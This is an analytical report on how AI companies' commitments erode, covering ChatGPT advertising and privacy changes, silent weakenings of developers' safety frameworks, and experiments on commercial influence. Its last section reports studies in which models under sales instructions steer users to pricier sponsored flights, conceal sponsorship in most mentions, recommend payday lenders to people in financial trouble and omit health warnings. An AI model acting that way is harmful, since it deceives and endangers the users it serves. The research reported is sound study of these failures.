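Sponsored Agents make the promise harder to interpret. OpenAI announced on 16 September, in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, that it was testing a format in which people click on an advertisement and then talk to an agent sponsored by the advertiser. They can ask it about a product's specifications, for example, and then go to the advertiser's website. 최 (2026) reports in *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험*, for the Korean news site iNews24, that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's ordinary answers and the user's earlier chats.

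OpenAI had signalled this in January, when it wrote that users might soon be able to ask an advertisement questions directly. Sponsored agents do not contradict the promise of answer independence, because their replies are not ChatGPT's answers. But if people get more of their product advice from these agents, the promise will cover less of what they read in ChatGPT, even if OpenAI never changes its wording. Users would then rely more on the label to distinguish advertising from ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's policy also bars advertisements that imitate ChatGPT closely enough to mislead people, but that rule will be hard to apply to a chat window inside ChatGPT.

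The "Ask ChatGPT" feature lets users share an advertisement with the assistant and ask about it. According to OpenAI's help page, ChatGPT can refer to that conversation in later chats if the user has turned on the relevant memory setting. An advertisement could therefore affect a later answer, but only after the user had chosen to discuss it.

Hitzig's forecast had not clearly come true by late November if judged by the five principles. It came true in April if judged by the limits that OpenAI announced alongside them, so her supporters and critics can both claim the result.

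### Personal data

OpenAI revised its US privacy policy on 30 April. According to PPC Land (2026), this was the first time the company had explicitly stated in the policy that it receives purchase data from advertisers and shares user information with marketing partners to target advertisements elsewhere. The policy also covers using personal data to promote OpenAI's own products. The Keyword reports that marketing cookies, which help companies recognise the same browser on different sites, are now on by default for free users.

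Some of this was probably already OpenAI's practice, since PPC Land describes arrangements that had been developing since February. Facebook's blunter policy of November 2009 may likewise have described existing practice, and YouTube widened exceptions for its moderators in December 2024 but didn't write them into its public policies until a year later. The cookie default is different because it determines what happens to people who never open the settings.

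None of these changes gives advertisers access to conversations, and sharing data with a partner is not necessarily selling it, so OpenAI may still be keeping its January promise as worded. But its descriptions of that promise have become narrower. In February the company said that advertisers had no access to users' chats, chat history, memories or personal details. Its 31 August summary of its principles mentioned only private conversations. The summary does not cancel the earlier promise, but it is a reason to check whether OpenAI uses the longer wording again.

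Targeting has also become more precise. From the start, OpenAI chose advertisements using the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier responses to advertisements. By August it also offered "custom audiences", which in online advertising usually means groups that the advertiser defines, often from a customer list. In February OpenAI had promised guardrails against narrow targeting. Whether custom audiences fit that promise depends on details such as the smallest group an advertiser may select.

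### How often advertisements appear

Four measurements give very different answers.

Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT ads are showing up* describes an early test on the mobile app. Evertune's *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* and SE Ranking's study both come from marketing companies with a commercial interest in the subject. The fourth measurement is an academic study, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, in which Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) examine who sees advertisements on the free and low-cost plans. Their audit with Ro Encarnación used 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and ethnic groups.

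| Source | Period in 2026 | Sample | Rate of advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search Engine Land | About March | 500 questions | About 20% of new conversations |
| Evertune | 21 May to 8 June | More than 401,000 prompts in 12 categories | About 12.5% of responses |
| SE Ranking | 23 July | 50,006 commercial prompts in 20 categories | 25.94% of prompts |
| Friedler and colleagues | Published in August | More than 127,000 conversations | Fewer than 3 per 100 conversations |

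The last rate is calculated from the audit's total of 3,602 advertisements, a figure reported in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. The rates in the table cannot be read as a trend, because each group asked different questions from different accounts. SE Ranking chose only commercial prompts, which advertisers are most likely to pay for. To measure a trend, someone would have to ask the same questions from the same kinds of account every month.

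SE Ranking's most alarming finding was that ChatGPT showed advertisements on 28.69% of healthcare prompts, compared with 2.64% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Southern points out that these were commercial queries that SE Ranking had classed as healthcare, not personal conversations about illness. SE Ranking did not publish the prompts. It had also chosen its AI Mode keywords because they triggered text advertisements in Google, and it collected those results 23 days earlier. The figures show that advertisements are common near some health-related shopping questions in ChatGPT, but not that OpenAI broke its placement rules.

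Advertisements appeared on 28.76% of prompts in the news and politics category, but this figure is even easier to misread because many of those prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and the leading advertiser was a direct-mail company. SE Ranking also tested relevance by comparing each advertisement with its own prompt and with randomly chosen ones. In this category, 54.2% of advertisements were no closer to their own prompt than to a random one, compared with 14.35% overall. A system that matches products to conversations this loosely may also misidentify which conversations are sensitive, though SE Ranking did not test that.

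Both studies support one of OpenAI's promises. SE Ranking found that advertisements always appeared below the answer, one at a time, and the academic audit found that they were clearly separated from ChatGPT's text. Both studies predate Sponsored Agents and the October test, so they are most useful as a baseline for later audits.

Friedler and colleagues also found that accounts representing lower-income users were more likely to get advertisements. Each extra $1,000 of median household income multiplied the odds by 0.98. If that relationship holds across the whole range, an account with an income $50,000 higher has 0.98^50, or about 36%, of the odds. Because 0.98 is rounded, the true factor could be anywhere between 0.975 and 0.985, which would give between 28% and 47%. The audit doesn't establish the cause, which might be advertisers' choices or differences between the simulated conversations.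 OpenAI never promised equal exposure to advertisements, so this is not erosion, but it does affect who would be harmed if the rules get weaker.

### Revenue and reach

OpenAI expanded its advertising business while revising the rules. It launched advertisements in the United States in February, announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand in March, and had added Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026) announced 31 more countries a week later. Only people on the free and Go plans would see advertisements there, as elsewhere, so OpenAI had kept its promise of an ad-free paid plan.

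OpenAI also made advertising easier to buy in May, when it introduced a self-service system, payment per click and tools for tracking purchases (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026). Payment per click gives OpenAI a direct reason to prefer designs that people click on, the same incentive that may have favoured fainter ad labels at Google. By the end of August, most campaigns used payment per click or bidding based on results.

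Annualised revenue, which projects the current rate over a full year, reportedly reached about $100 million within six weeks of launch and $1 billion by the end of August. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports goals of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030. The 2026 goal was demanding. Even if OpenAI had earned at the $1 billion rate from the first day of the test, it would have taken in about $560 million by 31 August and needed more than $1.9 billion in the last four months, an annual rate of nearly $6 billion. If the goal still stood, OpenAI had a strong reason to attract more advertisers, add ad space or raise prices that autumn. Google's search team faced similar pressure in 2019, when it feared missing a quarterly target.

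### Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic

Google extended advertising to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table*. In AI Mode, SE Ranking found ads on 29.45% of commercial queries, slightly more than in ChatGPT, and 71.1% of the ads came in pairs. In November, Southern's *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics* (2026) reported that clothing and electronics attracted most of the ads in Google's AI answers. Although the comparison is flawed, Google's low rate for healthcare suggests that competition does not force every company to place ads near health questions. Deda attributes this low rate to Google having had two decades to develop rules for sensitive subjects.

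Microsoft put advertisements in Bing Chat, now called Copilot, within two months of launching it in 2023. Researchers therefore have almost no ad-free period to use as a baseline, and would have to look for erosion in how the ads are labeled and placed.

Meta's approach is closer to the tracking that Srinivasan describes at Facebook. In October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on its apps. It said it would not target advertisements using conversations about subjects such as religion, health and politics. Users could not opt out, although the change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. The advertisements appear later and outside the conversation, so people can't easily tell whether a conversation prompted them. Outsiders will find it harder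 to check Meta's exclusions than OpenAI's, because they would need to talk to the assistant from test accounts and then compare the advertisements those accounts see on Facebook or Instagram.

In February 2026, Anthropic pledged to keep Claude free of advertisements and to keep advertisers from influencing its answers. It said it would explain why if it ever had to revisit the decision. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* predicts that Claude's ad-free status is "likely temporary", on the grounds that OpenAI's Sam Altman changed his mind about advertisements and that companies often attract users with an ad-free product before adding them.

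Altman's reversal is only weak evidence about what another company will do, especially one that depends less on free users. But Anthropic's pledge is voluntary too, and a change in its finances could make advertising more attractive. A forecaster could easily tell if Anthropic broke its pledge, because a single advertisement in Claude would be enough. OpenAI can add a category or narrow an exclusion many times without any one edit clearly breaking a promise.

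## Revisions of AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers can also weaken their safety frameworks one edit at a time. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks from its models and what it will do if it finds them. The developer typically sets a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It then promises measures such as tighter security or a delayed release if a model crosses it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies.

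These frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so the rate at which they weaken can't serve as a base rate for advertising labels or privacy settings. They are still useful evidence about erosion, because some of the companies that make AI assistants write them, compete with one another, and publish dated versions that anyone can compare. But many of the promises concern models that don't exist yet, so a company can weaken its framework without changing how it treats any current product.

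In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that xAI and Google DeepMind had made some commitments weaker or vaguer between versions without clear justification. They accepted that some of these changes might reflect learning, or might affect only what the companies disclose. They argued that outsiders have trouble telling adaptation from weakening without change logs that give reasons.

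### How to measure silent changes

In *Silent Revision*, a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them, counting any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may".

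Each commitment in the earlier version is retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved to another document, and the later version may add new ones. As with other safeguards, a change is material if it alters what a commitment covers or how it binds the company. Zhu also counts changes to what the company will disclose as material. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but renumbering a section is not. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defines the scope, whereas dropping one after "for example" is not. If a change strengthens a commitment in one respect and weakens it in another, Zhu counts the commitment as weakened.

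The next step is to ask what someone would learn from the company's account alone:

- **Announced:** the account makes clear what changed and in which direction. Meta, for example, stated in its change log that it had replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high-risk models.
- **Partially announced:** the account mentions the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and changed this to at least every twelve, but wrote only that it was "adjusting the update cadence".
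- **Silent:** the account does not identify the change at all. OpenAI replaced a promise to keep enabling outside research and government access with a discretionary clause, and did not mention it.

If a revision contains *A* announced, *P* partially announced and *S* silent changes, its silent revision rate is

strict rate = (*S* + *P*) / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

lenient rate = *S* / (*A* + *P* + *S*)

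The strict rate treats a partial announcement as silence, and the lenient rate gives the company credit for it.

In OpenAI's April 2025 revision, for example, Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not announce 10. The strict rate is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%, if partially announced changes count as unannounced, and the lenient rate is 10 / 42, or 24%, if they don't. Because there are so few changes, the 95% interval for the strict rate is wide, from 42% to 71%.

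Of the same 42 changes, 30 weakened or removed a commitment, 2 strengthened one and 10 added one. On the strict reading, OpenAI failed to identify 19 of the 30 weakenings, 1 of the 2 strengthenings and 4 of the 10 additions.

### What Zhu found

| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
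| OpenAI, April 2025 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind, September 2025 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| DeepMind, April 2026 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025–26 | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

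Companies gave an account of their changes for eight of the revisions. Of the 392 material changes in those revisions, the companies did not mention 118 (30%). For another 134 (34%), they named the general area of the change but not the details. Counting these as undisclosed too, as the strict reading does, brings the total to 252 (64%).

Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu counted, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. (The rows of the table add up to 307.) Leaving out changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment lowers the share to 70%.

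The 75% figure also leaves out 173 new commitments, so a forecaster who used it alone would miss most of what the companies added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, the share of weakenings would fall to 48%. That count probably overstates the strengthening, because a new commitment may be minor or say only that the company "may" do something, and a third of the additions came from Meta's rewrite. In DeepMind's latest revision and in Meta's, strengthened commitments outnumbered weakened ones even without the additions.

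Companies mentioned the general area of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but were less likely to make clear which way the change had gone. They did not mention the area for 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, and did not make the direction clear for 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. DeepMind, for instance, had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. It removed the figure and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

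The gap on the strict reading is less certain than Zhu's significance test (*p* = 0.022) suggests, because the test treats changes in the same revision as independent. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions, but a split at least that lopsided would occur about 7% of the time if direction made no difference. Several revisions also contain only two or four strengthenings to compare.

A low silent rate was more closely related to the number of separate items in an account than to its length, though eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most complete account is a redline, a copy with every edit marked, which Anthropic published for five of its eight revisions. Zhu traced one of these in full and found five material changes, all marked. On the strict reading, two of them would have been silent if Anthropic had published only its written summaries. California and the European Union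 now require developers to explain revisions, and Zhu proposes also requiring them to list each material change.

Some edits to safety frameworks don't come with a new version number, so someone who checks only for new versions will miss them. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework under the same version label and deleted words that had extended it to models matching the most capable ones, so that it covered only models exceeding them.

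### How reliable the numbers are

Zhu wrote the coding rules, used Anthropic's Claude for a first pass over all 710 commitments, and then reviewed the uncertain and disputed cases. No other human coded any of them independently. When two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty, they agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and in which direction they went, but much less on whether the company had announced them. Agreement on that question was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

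The lenient rate depends heavily on such judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partially announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, so a forecaster can rely on it more. However, the strict rate depends on how finely Zhu divides the text, and counting whole sections instead of single commitments lowers it to 49%.

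Using Anthropic's model to judge Anthropic's policy might also bias the results. If so, the bias did not obviously favour the company, since excluding Anthropic's revisions lowers the overall share of weakenings from 75% to 67%.

Zhu gives every commitment equal weight, so holding a meeting less often counts as much as abandoning a promise to stop training. The study also has no comparison group. Banks or drug makers might leave just as many changes out of their summaries, in which case the 64% figure would reflect how organisations normally write them.

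Finally, a written policy may not match practice, as YouTube's guidance to moderators showed. A developer could change its testing long before or after it edits its framework, or never follow the framework closely.

### Structural secrecy and decoupling

Zhu considers two explanations for the silent changes. One is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. In an organisation of specialists, each group sees its own part of the work, and there may be nobody who sees how many small departures have built up across the whole. The people who write a change log would then describe the themes they had in mind and miss many individual commitments that changed. This would make the log incomplete, but it would not make weakenings more likely to be left out than strengthenings.

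The other explanation is decoupling, which the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in 1977. An organisation may show outsiders a formal structure they approve of but work differently in practice. Such an organisation would publicise the safeguards it adds and say less about those it loosens.

Zhu concludes that the many partial announcements fit structural secrecy, while the gap between weakenings and strengthenings fits decoupling. The evidence for structural secrecy seems stronger. The gap largely disappears on the lenient reading, and it could arise simply because change logs cover some areas less fully than others. Companies left 78% of changes to governance unidentified but only 46% of changes to the scope of testing, so weakenings would go unidentified more often if they were concentrated in areas like governance. Comparing weakenings and strengthenings within each area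 would help to settle this. Zhu also compared documents with other documents, whereas decoupling is mainly about the difference between documents and conduct.

Zhu suggests that the people who write change logs may be most enthusiastic about the new measures, and does not infer that anyone meant to conceal anything. A forecaster has to compare the two texts directly, because the company's summary will omit many changes.

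### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic loosened parts of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in several steps before it openly dropped its promise to pause. The policy's third level of safeguards, ASL-3, protects mainly against the theft of models and their misuse for chemical or biological weapons.

| Date | Change | Direction | How Anthropic announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Promise to pause training or delay release if safety measures can't keep up, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" | Starting point | First version |
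| October 2024 | Interim measures allowed when ASL-3 safeguards aren't ready | Weaker | Silent, in Zhu's coding |
| October 2024 | Exception widened to cover rivals that pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Weaker | Not in the change log |
| October 2024 | Longest interval between full assessments extended from three months to six | Weaker | Change log, with reasons |
| March 2025 | New capability thresholds; no more promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Mixed | Change log, with reasons |
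| May 2025 | More kinds of insider excluded from the threats that ASL-3 security must stop | Weaker | Change log, with reasons |
| February 2026 | No more unilateral promise to pause; new public reports and goals | Weaker on pausing, stronger on disclosure | Long announcement |

The first change of October 2024 may have been modest, because the interim measures had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard. The change of May 2025 narrowed the ASL-3 standard just before Anthropic had to meet it, in the same month that Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect. Anthropic argued, perhaps correctly, that the risks in question did not depend much on theft by insiders.

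The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections among its own plans, but security strong enough to keep state-backed attackers from stealing its models is now an industry-wide recommendation.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's safeguards fall short of theirs. The promise does not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless.

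In return, Anthropic promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve any decision to proceed that relies heavily on comparing its models' risks with those of rivals' models.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the revision. First, its test results were ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous, and a longer laboratory study was also inconclusive. Second, governments had acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to put the strongest safeguards in place alone.

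This revision shows signs of both learning and drift by Barkett and colleagues' criterion. Anthropic had learned from experience that the tests were ambiguous, but Semafor reported that an executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic weakened the promise in anticipation of a situation it feared, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones race on, though the policy itself said this had "not yet arisen".

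Anthropic published a long explanation of its changes but did not mention 27 of the 86. It dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and it moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document without telling readers where to find them.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI had already made some of its safeguards depend on what other developers do. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

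The last condition prevents two companies from using the clause to undercut each other in turn, but it lets the least careful developer set the minimum. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of ten, with OpenAI at 9 and a rival at 6. After the rival's release, OpenAI could drop to 7. If a third company then released a similar system that scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. The condition about overall risk might stop this, but it becomes easier to meet as other companies make the world more dangerous, because OpenAI's own contribution to that risk then matters less.

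OpenAI disclosed the clause more clearly in its announcement than in its change log. In the change log, it wrote only of "maintaining responsible safeguards" if another company released such a system, which would not tell a reader that OpenAI's own safeguards could get weaker. In the announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements." Zhu codes the change as announced, which seems fair only if one counts the announcement as well as the change log.

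The change log also omits a footnote about models that OpenAI derives from one it judged to be below the "High" risk threshold. Under the footnote, these models ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to suspect a significant increase in capability. This rule is a reasonable way to avoid repeating tests, but it makes safety depend on someone noticing the increase.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals, and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for persuasion and disinformation under the framework. OpenAI retained its promise to halt development of any model that reaches the "Critical" threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped a comparable promise ten months later. But the clause about rivals also covers Critical systems, so a reckless rival might give OpenAI grounds to relax its own promise.

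### Whether one-sided restraint achieves anything

The developers argue that the risk to the world depends on everyone who builds powerful AI. If a careful company stops and the others don't, the others will still build dangerous systems, perhaps a little later. The careful company, meanwhile, will fall behind and lose much of its ability to study the most advanced models and influence policy. According to Anthropic, the world could be less safe if the company stopped and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

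In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe a second argument, that the revision should make it easier for Anthropic to report risks candidly. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to pause, so it had a strong incentive to conclude that the model hadn't.

AI governance researchers Williams and Freund criticised the revision at first but viewed it more favourably after studying it. They note that Anthropic lowered none of its existing protections, and that the wider exception had already made the promise to pause conditional. They would rather a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it won't keep.

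Williams and Freund still see real losses. Releasing a model in breach of the old promise would have damaged Anthropic's reputation and might have brought in regulators. A pause would have been a believable warning because it required a sacrifice, whereas a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies releasing the model would get much less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and rivals could copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They add that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

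Others object mainly that Anthropic did not do what people expected. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now put no value on any developer's safety promises. The wider exception of 2024 weakens the claim that Anthropic broke its commitments, but Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic let people believe the promise was binding.

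Much of the disagreement is about whether a pause by one leading company would change what other companies and governments do. Anthropic's argument is strong if it would not, but much weaker otherwise. There will be no direct evidence until a leading company pauses.

Every developer can also make the argument at almost any time by pointing to a less careful rival. If all of them accept it, none will hold back, however great the risk. Rivalry therefore gives even well-meaning companies a reason to weaken expensive safeguards.

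Competition between developers can strengthen the cheaper safeguards. OpenAI and DeepMind adopted safety frameworks within months of Anthropic's first, and Anthropic now promises to make a significant effort to match any rival's clearly better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. The promise does not require Anthropic to delay a release while it catches up.

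## Tests of commercial influence on assistants' answers

A company can bias an assistant's answers without changing its published rules. It might add a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an assistant receives before a conversation, or reward certain answers during training. OpenAI (2026) has promised that ChatGPT's answers "remain independent and unbiased", but comparing versions of its policies wouldn't reveal a breach of that promise. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out in *OpenAI's New Business Model* that users can't inspect the training either. Outsiders therefore have to test the answers.

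Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities. For a product *x*, a user *u* and a context *c*, it is

P(*x* | with the commercial intervention, *u*, *c*) − P(*x* | without it, *u*, *c*).

If an assistant would recommend a running shoe to 20 of every 100 runners without a sponsorship deal, and recommends it to 27 with one, the influence is seven percentage points. The same shift could also come from a company favouring its own products, or from sellers writing web pages to sway assistants. These causes can look the same in the answers but call for different remedies.

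### The basic test

1. Write prompts in matched pairs that are identical except for a commercial element, such as an instruction to favour a sponsor.
2. Run each prompt many times in fresh conversations, because the same question can get different answers.
3. Decide in advance what counts as favouring the sponsor, and score every answer by that rule. Researchers often use a second AI model as the judge.
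4. Subtract the rate without the commercial element from the rate with it.
5. Repeat the test on later versions of the same product.

When researchers write a model's system prompt themselves, they can add or remove a commercial instruction and compare the answers. OpenAI writes the system prompt for the ChatGPT app, so outsiders can only compare the app's answers over time or between groups of users.

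### Sponsored flights

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as booking assistants on a travel website, with a system prompt that gently encouraged them to favour sponsoring airlines. The model could recommend a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or a comparable unsponsored one for $500 to $700. The researchers ran each combination of model, reasoning mode and type of customer 100 times. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials.

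The models treated customers differently according to their apparent wealth. For customers who seemed poor, only eight models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. When models reasoned before answering, they recommended it 17.5 percentage points more often to customers who seemed rich and 9 points less often to those who seemed poor, though the decrease was within the margin of error.

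In another experiment, the customer had asked to book an unsponsored flight, but GPT-5.1 still brought up the sponsored one in 94% of trials. Across all models, about 65% of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Wu and colleagues also told ten models to promote payday lenders when this was "necessary for the user's benefit", then had a user in financial trouble ask them for advice. Nine of the ten recommended the lenders at least 60% of the time.

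Claude 4.5 Opus was the exception and almost never recommended the loans. But when it mentioned a sponsored flight, it left out the sponsorship at least 95% of the time, a difference that a single score for resistance to advertising would hide.

An instruction to act only in the customer's interest reduced sponsored recommendations in many models. But even with that instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A company that adds such an instruction should therefore test whether it works.

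### The replication on twelve models

Maier, Sopa and colleagues repeated these experiments in *Just Ask for a Table*, using ten models with downloadable weights and two older OpenAI models. On average, the ten models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in 53%. Rates for individual models ranged from 17% to 81%, so the broad finding holds for a largely different set of models.

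The exact numbers are much less reliable. In the team's first attempt, the judge ran out of room to finish its reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every answer as "unclear". The measured sponsored rate was 4.7%, while the original paper implied about 65%. In another case, the judge had access to the model's private reasoning, which contained the word "sponsoring", and wrongly recorded that the model had told the customer about the sponsorship. This made the measured rate of hidden sponsorship 3% instead of about 96%. Following the original paper's description would not have prevented either mistake.

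Even with the errors fixed, the sponsored rate for the same 1,000 answers was 47% with one judge, 65% with another and 71% with a third. Anyone who changed judges between tests of two versions of a product could easily mistake a gap of up to 24 points for a change in the product.

One of the replication's claims of close agreement looks mistaken. Maier and colleagues fitted a statistical model to GPT-3.5's choices and compared its baseline value, 0.81, with the 0.86 published by Wu and colleagues. The 0.81 is in log-odds and corresponds to a probability of 69%. The published values seem to be probabilities, because Wu and colleagues call them base rates and all of them lie between 0 and 1. If so, the two results differ by 17 percentage points rather than five.

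In the same analysis, raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's sponsored rate by at most 7 points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80 points. The model favoured sponsors because of its instructions, almost regardless of the size of the commission. A company under growing financial pressure would probably have to change the instructions or the training to get more sponsored recommendations.

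Maier and colleagues also tried four short requests that a customer could add.

| Added request | Sponsored rate, ten downloadable models |
|---|---|
| None | 46.9% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| List all flights in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

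The last request asks for a table and also tells the assistant to choose the cheapest flight, an instruction that works nearly as well without the table. The experiment did not test a request for a table alone, so it does not show whether a table works by itself, although the paper's title credits the table. Asking for the cheapest option also works best when price is the only important difference between the options, as it was here.

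### Raising the pressure in steps

In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) tested how much commercial pressure a model can withstand before it puts users at risk. They wrote 32 scenarios about health, finance, law, travel and shopping. In one, a person with diabetes asks about a sugary supplement. Each scenario had five versions of the system prompt.

| Level | Gist of the instruction |
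|---|---|
| P0 | Neutral assistant with no sales goal |
| P1 | Help customers find suitable products |
| P2 | Recommend products that meet sales targets |
| P3 | Maximise revenue; premium products are always appropriate |
| P4 | Only revenue counts; leave out warnings that might delay a purchase |

One AI model played the customer, and another scored each conversation from 1 (protected the customer) to 10 (fully followed the harmful instruction). Petrova and Burden called a score of 7 or more a catastrophic failure. Of the eight models tested, Claude Opus 4.5 had no catastrophic failures, GPT-5.2 had them in 2% of cases, and the other six had them in 17% to 41%. Grok 4.1, for example, told a customer on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions.

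The average score was 1.08 at P0 and roughly six times as high, or about 6.5, at P4. The paper labels its failure rates as results at P4, but an average that high would normally come with many more scores of 7 or above. The published rates may therefore pool several levels, in which case the failure rate at P4 was higher than the published figures.

The steps between pressure levels were also uneven. One published example at P2 made revenue the assistant's "sole objective", which sounds closer to P4. In an example at P0, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan a secret trip to Syria even though its instructions put customer safety first, so commercial pressure can't explain that failure. An AI model also improvised the customer's messages, so conversations at different levels differed in more than the instruction.

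The "missing red line" is the finding that models did not become more careful as the possible harm grew. Five of the eight became less careful, and the other three showed no clear relationship. But the severe and mild harms came from different scenarios, which may have been harder or easier for other reasons. A better test would change only the severity of the harm, such as by giving the same customer a mild allergy in one version and a fatal one in another.

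Despite these flaws, graded tests are well suited to studying erosion. If a developer's older model withstood P3 and its newer one fails at P2, a protection has weakened, even if no policy or advertisement has changed.

### From tests to deployed products

These experiments test whether a model complies when an operator, the business deploying it, tells it to favour a sponsor or sell harder. They do not show whether any company has made an assistant in public use behave this way. The results do suggest that the training of most tested models would not prevent a company from doing so.

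An advertisement can also influence a model that has not been told to favour the advertised product. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at Mount Sinai in New York gave 12 models 33 medical cases written by doctors, either alone or just after a clearly labelled drug advertisement. Across 258,559 responses, the models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the advertisement and 47.6% with it. They mentioned the advertisement in only 29.9% of a sample of written answers.

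Many of these shifts were between appropriate treatments, and the advertisements did not clearly lead models to recommend unsuitable drugs. The result applies only when the model reads the advertisement before answering. ChatGPT shows advertisements below the finished answer, so the nearest equivalent there is a user who shares an advertisement with ChatGPT and then asks for advice.

Advertisements can also reach assistants through the outside services they consult, such as shopping databases. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) checked 101,363 of these services in November and found evidence of advertising in 0.57% of them. Only 9.3% of the advertisements they collected were explicitly labeled as sponsored. Such advertising is rare so far, but it could bias an assistant's answer even if the assistant's developer has sold no advertising.

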